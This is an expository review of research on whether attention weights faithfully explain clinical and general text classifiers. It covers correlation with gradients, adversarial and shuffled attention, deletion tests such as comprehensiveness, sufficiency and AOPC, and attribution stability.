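$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

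"Attention is not Explanation" searched for adversarial attention weights that differed as much as possible from a model's original weights while barely changing its prediction. It measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69 instead of 1 when calculated with natural logarithms. On most tasks, it often found weights close to that maximum. For example, a model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original attention highlighted "waste" and the adversarial attention highlighted "was", but the probability stayed at 0.01.

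The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only attention vectors fairly similar to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, the weights could be changed almost arbitrarily with little effect on the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that the positive predictions behaved differently because a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes.

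For example, in an invented 200-word note, "diabetes" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value score of 6. The other words share the remaining weight, and each has a value score of −2. The logit is 2.8 and the probability is 0.94. Shuffling the weights will almost always give "diabetes" a tiny weight, which lowers the probability to 0.12. In a note without the word, every value score is −2, so the logit is −2 whatever the weights are. Highlighting a word in such a note can't identify the reason for the prediction, because no particular word accounts for it.

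The tau and shuffling tests can give opposite results. Attention influenced the prediction more in notes where the model predicted diabetes, yet tau was lower for those notes (0.38 against 0.47). Tau depends on the order of 1,900 words, while the shuffling test depends mainly on the few with large weights.

### The same tests on hospital notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the work with outcomes that cannot be identified from a single word. Three of its five tasks use MIMIC-III: readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient has (phenotyping). In the other two, the model predicts readmission for surgical complications, using records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital. The inputs average between 2,600 and 3,900 tokens.

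The table gives the average tau between attention and gradients. Where there are two figures, the first is for patients without the outcome and the second for patients with it.

| Task | Recurrent encoder | Projection encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Death within a year | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
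| Phenotyping | 0.24 | 0.89 |

The two rankings agree on 62% to 75% of word pairs with the recurrent encoder and on 78% to 95% with the projection encoder. Jain and colleagues then shuffled the weights 100 times per note and searched for adversarial attention as before. The prediction stayed the same in a large majority of cases. In one note, the search changed the attention weights substantially, but the output rose only from 0.694 to 0.699.

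This was also true of the projection encoder, where attention agreed well with gradients. So other attention weights can produce the same prediction even when the original weights rank words much as gradients do. When a model adds up weak evidence from thousands of words, many different sets of weights can give the same total.

In a new experiment, Jain and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the words in each note, which gives every word a log-odds score for how strongly it indicates the outcome. They put the absolute values of these scores through a softmax and used the result in place of the recurrent model's attention weights. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

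| Model | Readmission | Death | Knee | Hip | Phenotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Recurrent, no attention | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| The same model, log-odds weights swapped in at test time | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent, log-odds weights throughout training | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

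Replacing the learned attention weights in a trained mortality model lowered the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.80, even though the new weights often differed considerably from the old ones. The area under the precision-recall curve fell further, from 0.47 to 0.41 for mortality and from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping. The knee and hip test sets contain only 48 and 75 complications, so differences of a few hundredths there may be due to chance.

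Attention raised the recurrent model's AUC by 8 to 13 points. But the log-odds weights were nearly as good, so the gain doesn't depend on the particular weights the model learned. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so an individual patient's probability could change noticeably without changing the AUC.

### The reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the finding that attention and gradients correlate weakly, but criticizes the shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace set the weights independently of those parameters, and separately for each text. With 1,900 weights to adjust and only one probability to match, a failed search would be surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without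 being the only one. They propose four tests and apply them to the same kind of recurrent model.

One test in "Attention is not not Explanation" checks whether a task needs attention by retraining each model with equal attention weights on every word. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. It hardly changed on two news datasets, which the paper dropped because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

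"Attention is not not Explanation" also reports training the same model eight times with different random starting values, to measure how much attention varies without adversarial training. Attention varied a lot for notes without diabetes, so the adversarial vectors for those notes are less remarkable than they seemed. This weakens the claim that attention is unusually easy to manipulate, but the variation is still a problem for hospitals, because if retraining alone changes which words are highlighted in a note, the highlights are a poor guide to why the patient got that prediction.

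The third test imposes the recurrent model's attention weights on a much simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, the simpler network should perform better with them.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
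| Weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. Instead of adjusting weights one text at a time, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to match the original's predictions $\hat y_b$ while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original's $\alpha_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}=|\hat y_a-\hat y_b|-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

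KL also measures the difference between two distributions, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention. On diabetes, one such model kept the F1 score of 0.775 and changed the average prediction by only 0.015, although its attention diverged from the original by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. At a divergence of 0.65, the F1 score dropped to 0.690. The adversary was hardest to train for positive diabetes notes, which is consistent with Jain and Wallace's exception.

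The low score of 0.503 in the table is not quite a fair comparison of the adversary's attention with the original's, because those weights come from the adversary with the F1 score of 0.690, which had already lost accuracy. The film reviews give a fairer comparison, because there the adversary matched the original's accuracy. Its weights still gave the simple network an F1 score of only 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights. On anemia, both sets of weights worked equally well.

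"Attention is not not Explanation" considerably weakens the adversarial result. Finding an alternative attention vector for one note is weak evidence that any model would produce it. The paper also refutes the idea that attention weights are arbitrary, by showing that another network can make good use of them. However, this test can't distinguish words that are useful for the task from words the original model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversarially trained model also confirms the narrower claim that a model can make the same predictions with quite different attention. They conclude that this should worry anyone who wants one true account of how the words led to the prediction, but that attention may still be fine for those who want only a plausible rationale.

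The clinical follow-up's tests with shuffled and adversarial weights have the same weakness. Its log-odds experiment is less exposed to it because one fixed rule sets the weights for every note. One version of that experiment also uses these weights throughout training, so it doesn't detach attention from a finished model.

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) defend attention differently, arguing that the critics chose tasks where it matters little. When the input is a single text, the weight at each position depends only on that position's vector, so the attention layer acts as a gate that scales each vector. Training and testing with equal weights lowered accuracy on such tasks by about half a percentage point on average. When the model had to compare two sentences, the same change lowered accuracy from 76% to 34%.

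"Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" concludes that attention weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction in single-text tasks, where attention acts as a gate. This goes too far, since a gate that shuts out a word does affect the prediction, and making the weights equal lowered the diabetes model's F1 by seven points. But most clinical prediction uses a single text, which is where, by the paper's argument, attention should explain least.

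### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think the dispute overlooked an obvious alternative. Both sides wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and researchers had already designed attribution methods to find them. These methods usually follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one point in it. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

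Convenience is not much of an argument for attention either, since computing a plain gradient takes only one line of code.

Their argument applies to a developer who wants to know what the model is doing. They allow that attention might suit other purposes, and mention a study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. It might similarly help a clinical coder find the relevant paragraph in a long discharge summary. But their argument also applies to a hospital that wants to know whether the model relies on a template, even if nobody there writes software.

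Bastings and Filippova don't say which attribution method to use, although the methods differed greatly in the test with planted words. They also concede that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense, because no such list can fully account for a deep network's prediction.

### From one attention layer to 144 heads

The early studies apply best to coding models with label-wise attention. CAML and PLM-ICD have a single attention layer just before the output, much like Jain and Wallace's models, and CAML's convolutional encoder resembles one they tested. A BERT encoder thoroughly mixes information from different words, so there is no reason to expect attention to agree more closely with gradients in PLM-ICD.

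Shuffling the attention in a recurrent model changes only the final average. Shuffling it in layer 3 of a BioBERT model that predicts from [CLS] also changes the vectors from which layers 4 to 12 compute their queries and keys, so the effect depends on which layer is shuffled. The prediction may therefore change in BioBERT even though it stayed the same in the recurrent model.

Brunner and colleagues proved that alternative weights also exist for BERT's own attention heads on longer texts. There may be little room for alternatives when one token has nearly all the weight. As with the adversarial search, the proof doesn't show that training would ever produce the alternative weights.

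Testing whether attention agrees with gradients in a BERT-type model required new experiments. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned DistilBERT on five general datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. They compared attention rollout with LIME, integrated gradients, two approximations of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which scores words by how far the network's internal values differ from those for a baseline input. They used 500 texts per dataset and also ran the comparison on a recurrent model with its raw attention weights.

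| Average tau | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between attention and the attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Among the attribution methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |

(The second row leaves out comparisons between each SHAP approximation and the method it builds on.)

Attention agreed with the other methods about as poorly in DistilBERT as in the recurrent model, but the attribution methods no longer agreed with each other either. Attention agreed with them slightly more than they agreed among themselves. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other. The original argument therefore loses an important support, since Jain and Wallace had found that gradients and leave-one-out matched each other better than attention matched either.

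The settings may account for part of the disagreement. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline, which did badly in the planted-word test, and ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies for texts of up to 240 tokens. Tau also exaggerates the disagreement. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), the longer version of the study, shows a sentence on which the average tau was 0.01 although nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically".

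The 2021 paper also repeats the equal-weights test on DistilBERT. Accuracy fell from 0.890 to 0.879 on long film reviews and from 0.842 to 0.823 on short ones. It fell much further, from 0.779 to 0.599, on one of the sentence-pair tasks. So even a transformer can do some single-text tasks almost as well without learned attention. It's unclear whether this holds for BioBERT on clinical notes, but it may well hold for some outcomes, because in the clinical follow-up the logistic regression, which ignores word order, matched the recurrent models. Anyone who publishes attention highlights from a clinical model could run the same check.

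Raw attention also ranks tokens in nearly the same order whichever label is being explained. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares each method's token ranking for one class with its ranking for another in transformer text classifiers. The average rank correlation (tau) was close to 1 for raw attention and rollout, and below 0.05 for several methods that combine attention with gradients. An attention display from such a model therefore can't agree with the gradients for every label.

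### Gradients are no ground truth

If attention and gradients rank the words of a note differently, at least one ranking is wrong, assuming a true order of importance exists, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, though they think attention's weak correlation with several measures of importance should make practitioners cautious.

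Neely and colleagues object that judging attention by its agreement with another method assumes that the other method is nearly ideal. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment that gives good reason to doubt this assumption. It tested whether gradient-based maps for image models change when the network has random weights or has learned from random labels. Most methods produced maps that looked similar to those from a properly trained network, and only two methods fully passed the test.

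The choice of gradient method also matters. Jain and Wallace's measure amounts to the absolute value of Input×Gradient. The planted-word test, which used the signed version, suggests that this measure was reasonable for their recurrent model but would be a poor one for BioBERT.

Low correlation between attention and gradient scores doesn't by itself show that either method is wrong. But it does mean the two aren't interchangeable, so one can't, for example, cite the theoretical properties of gradients in support of an attention display. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support.

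Choosing between the methods requires outside information, such as words planted in the text or the change in the prediction when words are removed. The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests of this kind. The 2022 version also suggests asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition, which is riskier advice for a hospital because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

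### Recent clinical comparisons

Two studies from 2026 make this comparison in intensive care, using measurements instead of notes. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) predicted sepsis up to six hours ahead from 40 variables recorded hourly, using a public dataset of 40,336 patients. Their best model combined a convolutional network with transformer layers. They averaged its attention over heads, time steps and patients to get one score per variable, then compared these scores with SHAP.

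Attention and SHAP both emphasized heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. Their results partly differed for glucose, white blood cell count, respiratory rate and temperature. SHAP tended to give more weight to laboratory values, while attention sometimes gave more weight to vital signs. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues suggest that attention does this because nurses and monitors record vital signs so often, which gives the model a detailed picture of how the patient's condition changes. They treat attention only as supporting evidence.

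Their explanation is reasonable but untested, and they describe the agreement between the two methods in words without giving a correlation. Averages over thousands of patients can also match while the rankings for an individual patient differ. They report that both kinds of explanation stayed stable when they held out a different part of the data, with scores of 0.91 for SHAP and 0.88 for attention. Stability is useful, but an unfaithful method, such as an attention display that always highlights [SEP], can also score very well on it.

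*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares explanation methods on structured data from MIMIC-IV, for tasks including predicting death and length of stay. The most consistently faithful method weights attention by its gradients and combines the result across layers. It was about as faithful as integrated gradients and roughly 15 times faster.

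The four-token sepsis example in the previous section suggests why combining attention with gradients helps. In that example, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gives the token's contribution to the logit, so [SEP] drops from first place to a score of zero and "sepsis" ranks first.

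## Testing whether the highlighted words change the prediction

If the highlighted words led a model to its prediction, removing them from the note should change the prediction. Anyone who can run the model can check this. The check works the same way for attention weights, gradients or any other ranking of words.

### Removing the words, then keeping only the words

The test takes three runs. Run the model on the full note and record the probability of the predicted label. Rank the words by score, delete the top $k$ or replace each with the mask token, and run the model again. Then go back to the full note, keep only the top $k$ words, and run it a third time. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, define two measures from these runs:

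$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full note $x$, $r$ stands for the highlighted words, and $x\setminus r$ is the note without them. The label stays fixed, even if the model would predict a different one for the altered note.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of readmission. The probability falls to 0.35 without the top ten words and to 0.70 with only those ten words. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so this is a good result, showing that the prediction depends heavily on these ten words and changes little without the rest.

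Both measures can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the words that supposedly supported its prediction. Negative sufficiency, which is less odd, means that it became more confident when given only those words. On a clinical triage task, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the top words alone gave a higher probability than the full description of the patient, and concluded that filler sentences lower the model's confidence. The model may also assign too high a probability to a text made up entirely of alarming words, because real triage notes aren't written that way.

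The result depends on $k$, so DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) because it corresponds to the area above a graph of the probability as more tokens are removed. In a 2,000-token discharge summary, the five settings remove between 20 and 1,000 tokens. Most displays highlight far fewer than 1,000, so the separate results are worth reporting along with the average.

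### Random words, unimportant words and other training runs

A comprehensiveness of 0.45 means little by itself, because removing any ten words might lower the probability. The most important control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen words. DeYoung and colleagues did this ten times per dataset and averaged the results. The table gives average comprehensiveness for a model that passes BERT's output through a recurrent network and then a single attention layer.

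| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Sentence implication | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Outside the film reviews, attention was barely better than random. LIME did best everywhere, but the test favors it because LIME computes its scores by removing words, as the test does.

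ERASER also includes full articles about clinical trials, for which the model has to predict whether a treatment raised, lowered or didn't affect an outcome. These articles were too long for BERT, so the model used only a recurrent network. Its attention matched the evidence that people had marked far better than the other scores did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.506, against 0.016 for gradients and 0.014 for random scores. Yet removing the words that attention highlighted made no more difference to the prediction than removing random words (comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random words). The model performed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.43, and a model that mostly guesses may not depend much on any particular words, but gradients still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.046.

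Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn the random control into a statistical test. For each text, they draw 50 random sets of tokens, each as large as the highlighted set, and count how often the highlighted tokens preserve more of the prediction than a random set does. This share, the win rate, is about 50% for a ranking no better than chance. They tested attention and gradients in seven generative models on four general English datasets, for a total of 56 combinations. When they deleted the remaining tokens, 18 combinations had win rates below 50%. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often picked function words at the start of the sentence. Few were far below 50%, so it is fairer to call most of them no better than random, rather than worse.

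Removing the lowest-ranked words is also a useful check, because it should barely change the prediction. If deleting "the" and "Thursday" lowers the probability as much as deleting "sepsis", the ranking is wrong.

One should also repeat the whole test on several models that differ only in their random training seed, in case the result is specific to one training run. The highlighted words can also vary with the seed. *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025) pools the evidence from medical coding models that differ only by seed, which would add nothing if they all highlighted the same words.

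### A note with holes

Removing the forty most informative words from a discharge summary leaves a text unlike anything the model saw in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution. If the predicted probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the unusual text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. For a given trained model, only the words changed, so they must have caused the change in prediction. The problem, they argue, is that a model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on accidents, such as its random initial weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They imagine a BERT that has learned to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred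 in the sentiment data. The comprehensiveness score therefore depends on a prediction that the data never taught the model to make.

Some ways of removing words reduce a model's accuracy less than others. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each on two general datasets, removed random tokens in five ways, and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token, or left them in place and blocked all attention to them. On film reviews, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and replacing them with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than masking did. The choice may matter less for sufficiency, because Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, got similar scores from deletion and masking.

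To get models used to missing tokens, Hase and colleagues fine-tune them with a second copy of every text that keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to missing tokens. It also lowered many of the scores. On the articles about clinical trials, the comprehensiveness of the top words fell from 0.48 to 0.34 for LIME and from 0.27 to 0.21 for integrated gradients.

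They take such drops as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the original scores. That is probably part of the reason, but this kind of training also teaches a model to use whatever evidence is left, so the top words may actually matter less to it. The new scores apply only to the retrained model, so a hospital that wants to rely on them has to deploy that model in place of the one it already uses.

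Basu and Chakraborty keep the model unchanged and replace the removed words with words from other texts. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, with a win rate of 92%, while replacing them lowers it to 0.61, with a win rate of 68%.

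Switching from deletion to filling moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 tests of attention (18%). The largest change was from 86% to 43%. Filling usually gave lower win rates than deletion on short texts but higher ones on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting most of a long review damages it badly. Clinical notes are longer still. It seems wise to run both versions and trust a result only if they agree.

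### Deletion tests on hospital stays

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ModernBERT model on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the hospital stay was longer than the median. They explained its predictions with LIME, then removed LIME's top ten tokens one at a time from 20 test notes. Removing the first one or two usually caused a sharp drop in the predicted probability, but after the third or fourth, further removals barely changed it. Removing random tokens had a weaker and more gradual effect.

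LIME's first few tokens passed the test, but most of the others on its list added little. Shading all ten tokens would lead readers to think they all mattered.

The top tokens also included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After Miok and colleagues filtered these out, words like "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) ranked highest. They acknowledge that filtering can discard meaningful expressions. If removing "Your" from the input changes the prediction, leaving it out of the explanation also makes the explanation less faithful, even though it looks more plausible.

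In their last demonstration, Miok and colleagues tested how a clinical model handles notes with missing words. They wrote a short note about a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to make 500 copies with random words removed. The model gave 86 of the copies a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to gibberish. LIME fits its scores to such predictions, so the objection applies to LIME as well as to the test. But Miok and colleagues don't report the probability for the intact note. Some of the copies still contained "diabetes" and "chronic", and a high probability for those may be reasonable.

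### When the note repeats itself

Repeated evidence is as much a problem for these tests as it is for occlusion. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a toy model that shows why:

$$f(x)=0.7\,(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\lor x_4)$$

Suppose a clinical note mentions sepsis twice and a breathing tube twice, and the model's output is 1. If either mention of sepsis has the same effect as both, removing one leaves the output at 1. A test that removes a single word would therefore show that sepsis had no influence, although it accounts for most of the output.

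The same model can make comprehensiveness and sufficiency contradict each other. Compare two explanations, each with two highlighted words:

| Highlighted words | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mentions of sepsis | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| One mention of sepsis, one of the tube | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first row does better on comprehensiveness and the second on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict how much the output changes when the input does. They conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should reveal about the model,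 and that anyone choosing a measure has to justify it by how the explanation will be used. Comprehensiveness suits a hospital that wants to know whether a prediction would hold without a template, while sufficiency is more useful to a coder who wants the shortest passage that supports a code.

Removing all mentions of a finding together partly solves the problem of repeated evidence, but synonyms and abbreviations make it hard to find every mention.

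### Comparing scores between models

It is tempting to compare AOPC between two models and call the one with the higher score easier to explain. Edin and colleagues show why this fails, using two linear models of four features that are all present:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4, \qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Removing the features of $f_1$ in order of their coefficients, which is the correct order for a linear model, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each step, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but $f_2$ scores higher because it relies mainly on one feature.

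Normalized AOPC corrects for this by finding the lowest and highest averages that any ordering of the features could produce for that model and that text, and placing the actual score between them:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for $f_1$, and 0.35 and 0.90 for $f_2$, so both perfect rankings now score 1. An imperfect ranking with an average fall of 0.725 would score 0.90 for $f_1$ but 0.68 for $f_2$.

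Real models differ as much as these toy ones. On very short restaurant and shop reviews, the upper limit on AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Even two copies of the same model trained with different random seeds can have different limits.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Twelve words already have 479 million orderings, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds up orderings one word at a time and keeps only the best few. At BERT's maximum of 512 tokens, this took about ten minutes per text on a fast graphics processor. The number of model runs grows with the square of the length, so a discharge summary of 2,000 tokens would take more than two and a half hours. The beam also had to be 200 times as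 wide for models for one of the five datasets, a set of news articles.

Normalizing AOPC often changed which model came out as more faithfully explained, but it rarely changed the order of attribution methods within one model. Plain AOPC is therefore usually enough for the comparison that matters most here, whether attention or gradients better explain a particular readmission model. Normalization also doesn't fix the other problems, because the search for the limits still runs the model on the same texts with words removed.

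### When an expert's reasons are not enough for the model

The same tests work on words that a person chose. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. Each report's label was the organ where the cancer began, one of 69 sites. Specialists had marked 99,125 evidence spans, the pieces of text that justify a label, which many papers call rationales. An average span had 14 words and covered about 4% of its report.

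The researchers trained separate models on different parts of the reports and tested all of them on the same 22,012 full reports, instead of running one model on altered reports. The models were versions of Clinical-Longformer, a BERT-style model for long clinical texts. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 69 sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones.

| Training text | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
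|---|---|---|
| Evidence spans only | 0.801 | 0.437 |
| Reports with the evidence spans removed | 0.881 | 0.553 |
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| Full reports and 96,679 evidence spans | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| Full reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 |

Removing the specialists' evidence from the training text barely affected performance, but training on that evidence alone made it much worse. Pathology reports probably name or imply the organ in several places, so the rest of the report still contains the answer. The first row is also a little unfair to the specialists, because that model was trained on 14-word snippets and then tested on reports of more than 500 words, so its input was unfamiliar too.

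Adding the spans to the training data helped much less than adding the same number of new reports. A second version of the model, with an extra attention mechanism for phrases, gained more from the spans (macro F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.617), but adding reports again helped more (0.625). Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. They also tried keeping only the spans with good sufficiency, calculated from the separately trained models, but the benefit was inconsistent.

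An expert may have marked the right words even if the model can't reproduce its prediction from them alone. The model may combine those words with other relevant parts of the report, or it may rely on something irrelevant, such as a laboratory's standard heading. It may also perform poorly on text fragments. A sufficiency score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so one has to test which of the other words change the prediction. But a poor score is a good reason not to assume that the model used the expert's evidence just because it was in the report.

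Kamp and colleagues reach a similar view from general text. They measured the sufficiency of human-marked evidence in six datasets for four small language models, and found that good sufficiency didn't predict whether the evidence would help in training. They suggest calling the measure "contextual impact" because it mainly captures how the surrounding words affect the prediction. It also depends on the model, so the same human evidence can be enough for one model but not for another. Without the context, BERT's predictions generally became less confident, while ModernBERT's generally became more confident.

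### Asking a language model to score the words

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) used AOPC in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* to test whether GPT-4o could identify the words BioLinkBERT relied on. They had fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a biomedical relative of BERT, to judge whether a clinical study is methodologically rigorous. The model reads records of published research, not patient notes.

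For each of 200 studies, GPT-4o was first given the change in the prediction when each token was masked separately. Over ten rounds, it then chose further combinations of tokens to mask, and finally it scored every token. It was given the tokens themselves in one version and only their positions in the other.

Some tokens count for rigour and others against it, so Zhou and colleagues masked the two groups separately:

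$$\frac{1}{K_p+K_n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\big[P(x)-P(x^{(i)})\big]+\sum_{j=1}^{K_n}\big[P(x^{(j)})-P(x)\big]\right)$$

$P$ is the probability of "rigorous", $x^{(i)}$ is the text without its top $i$ positive tokens, and $x^{(j)}$ is the text without its top $j$ negative tokens. $K_p$ and $K_n$ are the numbers of positive and negative tokens. Masking a negative token should raise the probability, so a good ranking makes both sums positive.

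| Method | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, tokens visible | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did badly, and giving it the words made almost no difference. Masking its supposedly negative tokens lowered the probability instead of raising it. Zhou and colleagues reversed all the signs to check whether GPT-4o had them backwards, but masking either group still lowered the probability. Nearly random scores would give the same result if masking almost any words lowers the probability a little. A random control would have settled whether that was the cause, but the study has none.

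GPT-4o's failure is striking because the prompt already contained the results of masking each token separately, and a few lines of code could have ranked the tokens by those results. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per text. The version tested dates from November 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

Integrated gradients and SHAP had almost equal overall scores, but the correlation between their token scores was only 0.37. Two methods can therefore do equally well on a deletion test and still highlight rather different words. The baseline for integrated gradients was a text of padding tokens, which the classifier gave an 11.7% probability of being rigorous. Zhou and colleagues note that this may inflate the scores of words that favour rigour.

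### Stability is a separate test

A clinician would reasonably expect two nearly identical notes with the same predicted risk to have similar highlights. Deletion tests don't check this because they examine one note at a time. Miok and colleagues warn that LIME can give the same note different scores on different runs, because it removes words at random. They extend their general criticism to SHAP, but ran only LIME and didn't measure how much its scores varied.

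*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) measured stability by searching for the small change to a text that would most disturb its attributions. The method finds the words whose replacement is likely to matter, asks a masked language model for substitutes that fit the context, and keeps a substitute only if the predicted label stays the same. It then compares the attributions before and after the change using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of scores are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if every sign has flipped.

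One example is a patient's review of the antidepressant Zoloft. The patient "didn't feel much better or happier" and felt drowsy. Changing "happier" to "anything" left the model's confidence in its predicted rating at 1.0, but the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the change was −0.32. Many words that had counted for the rating now counted against it, and vice versa.

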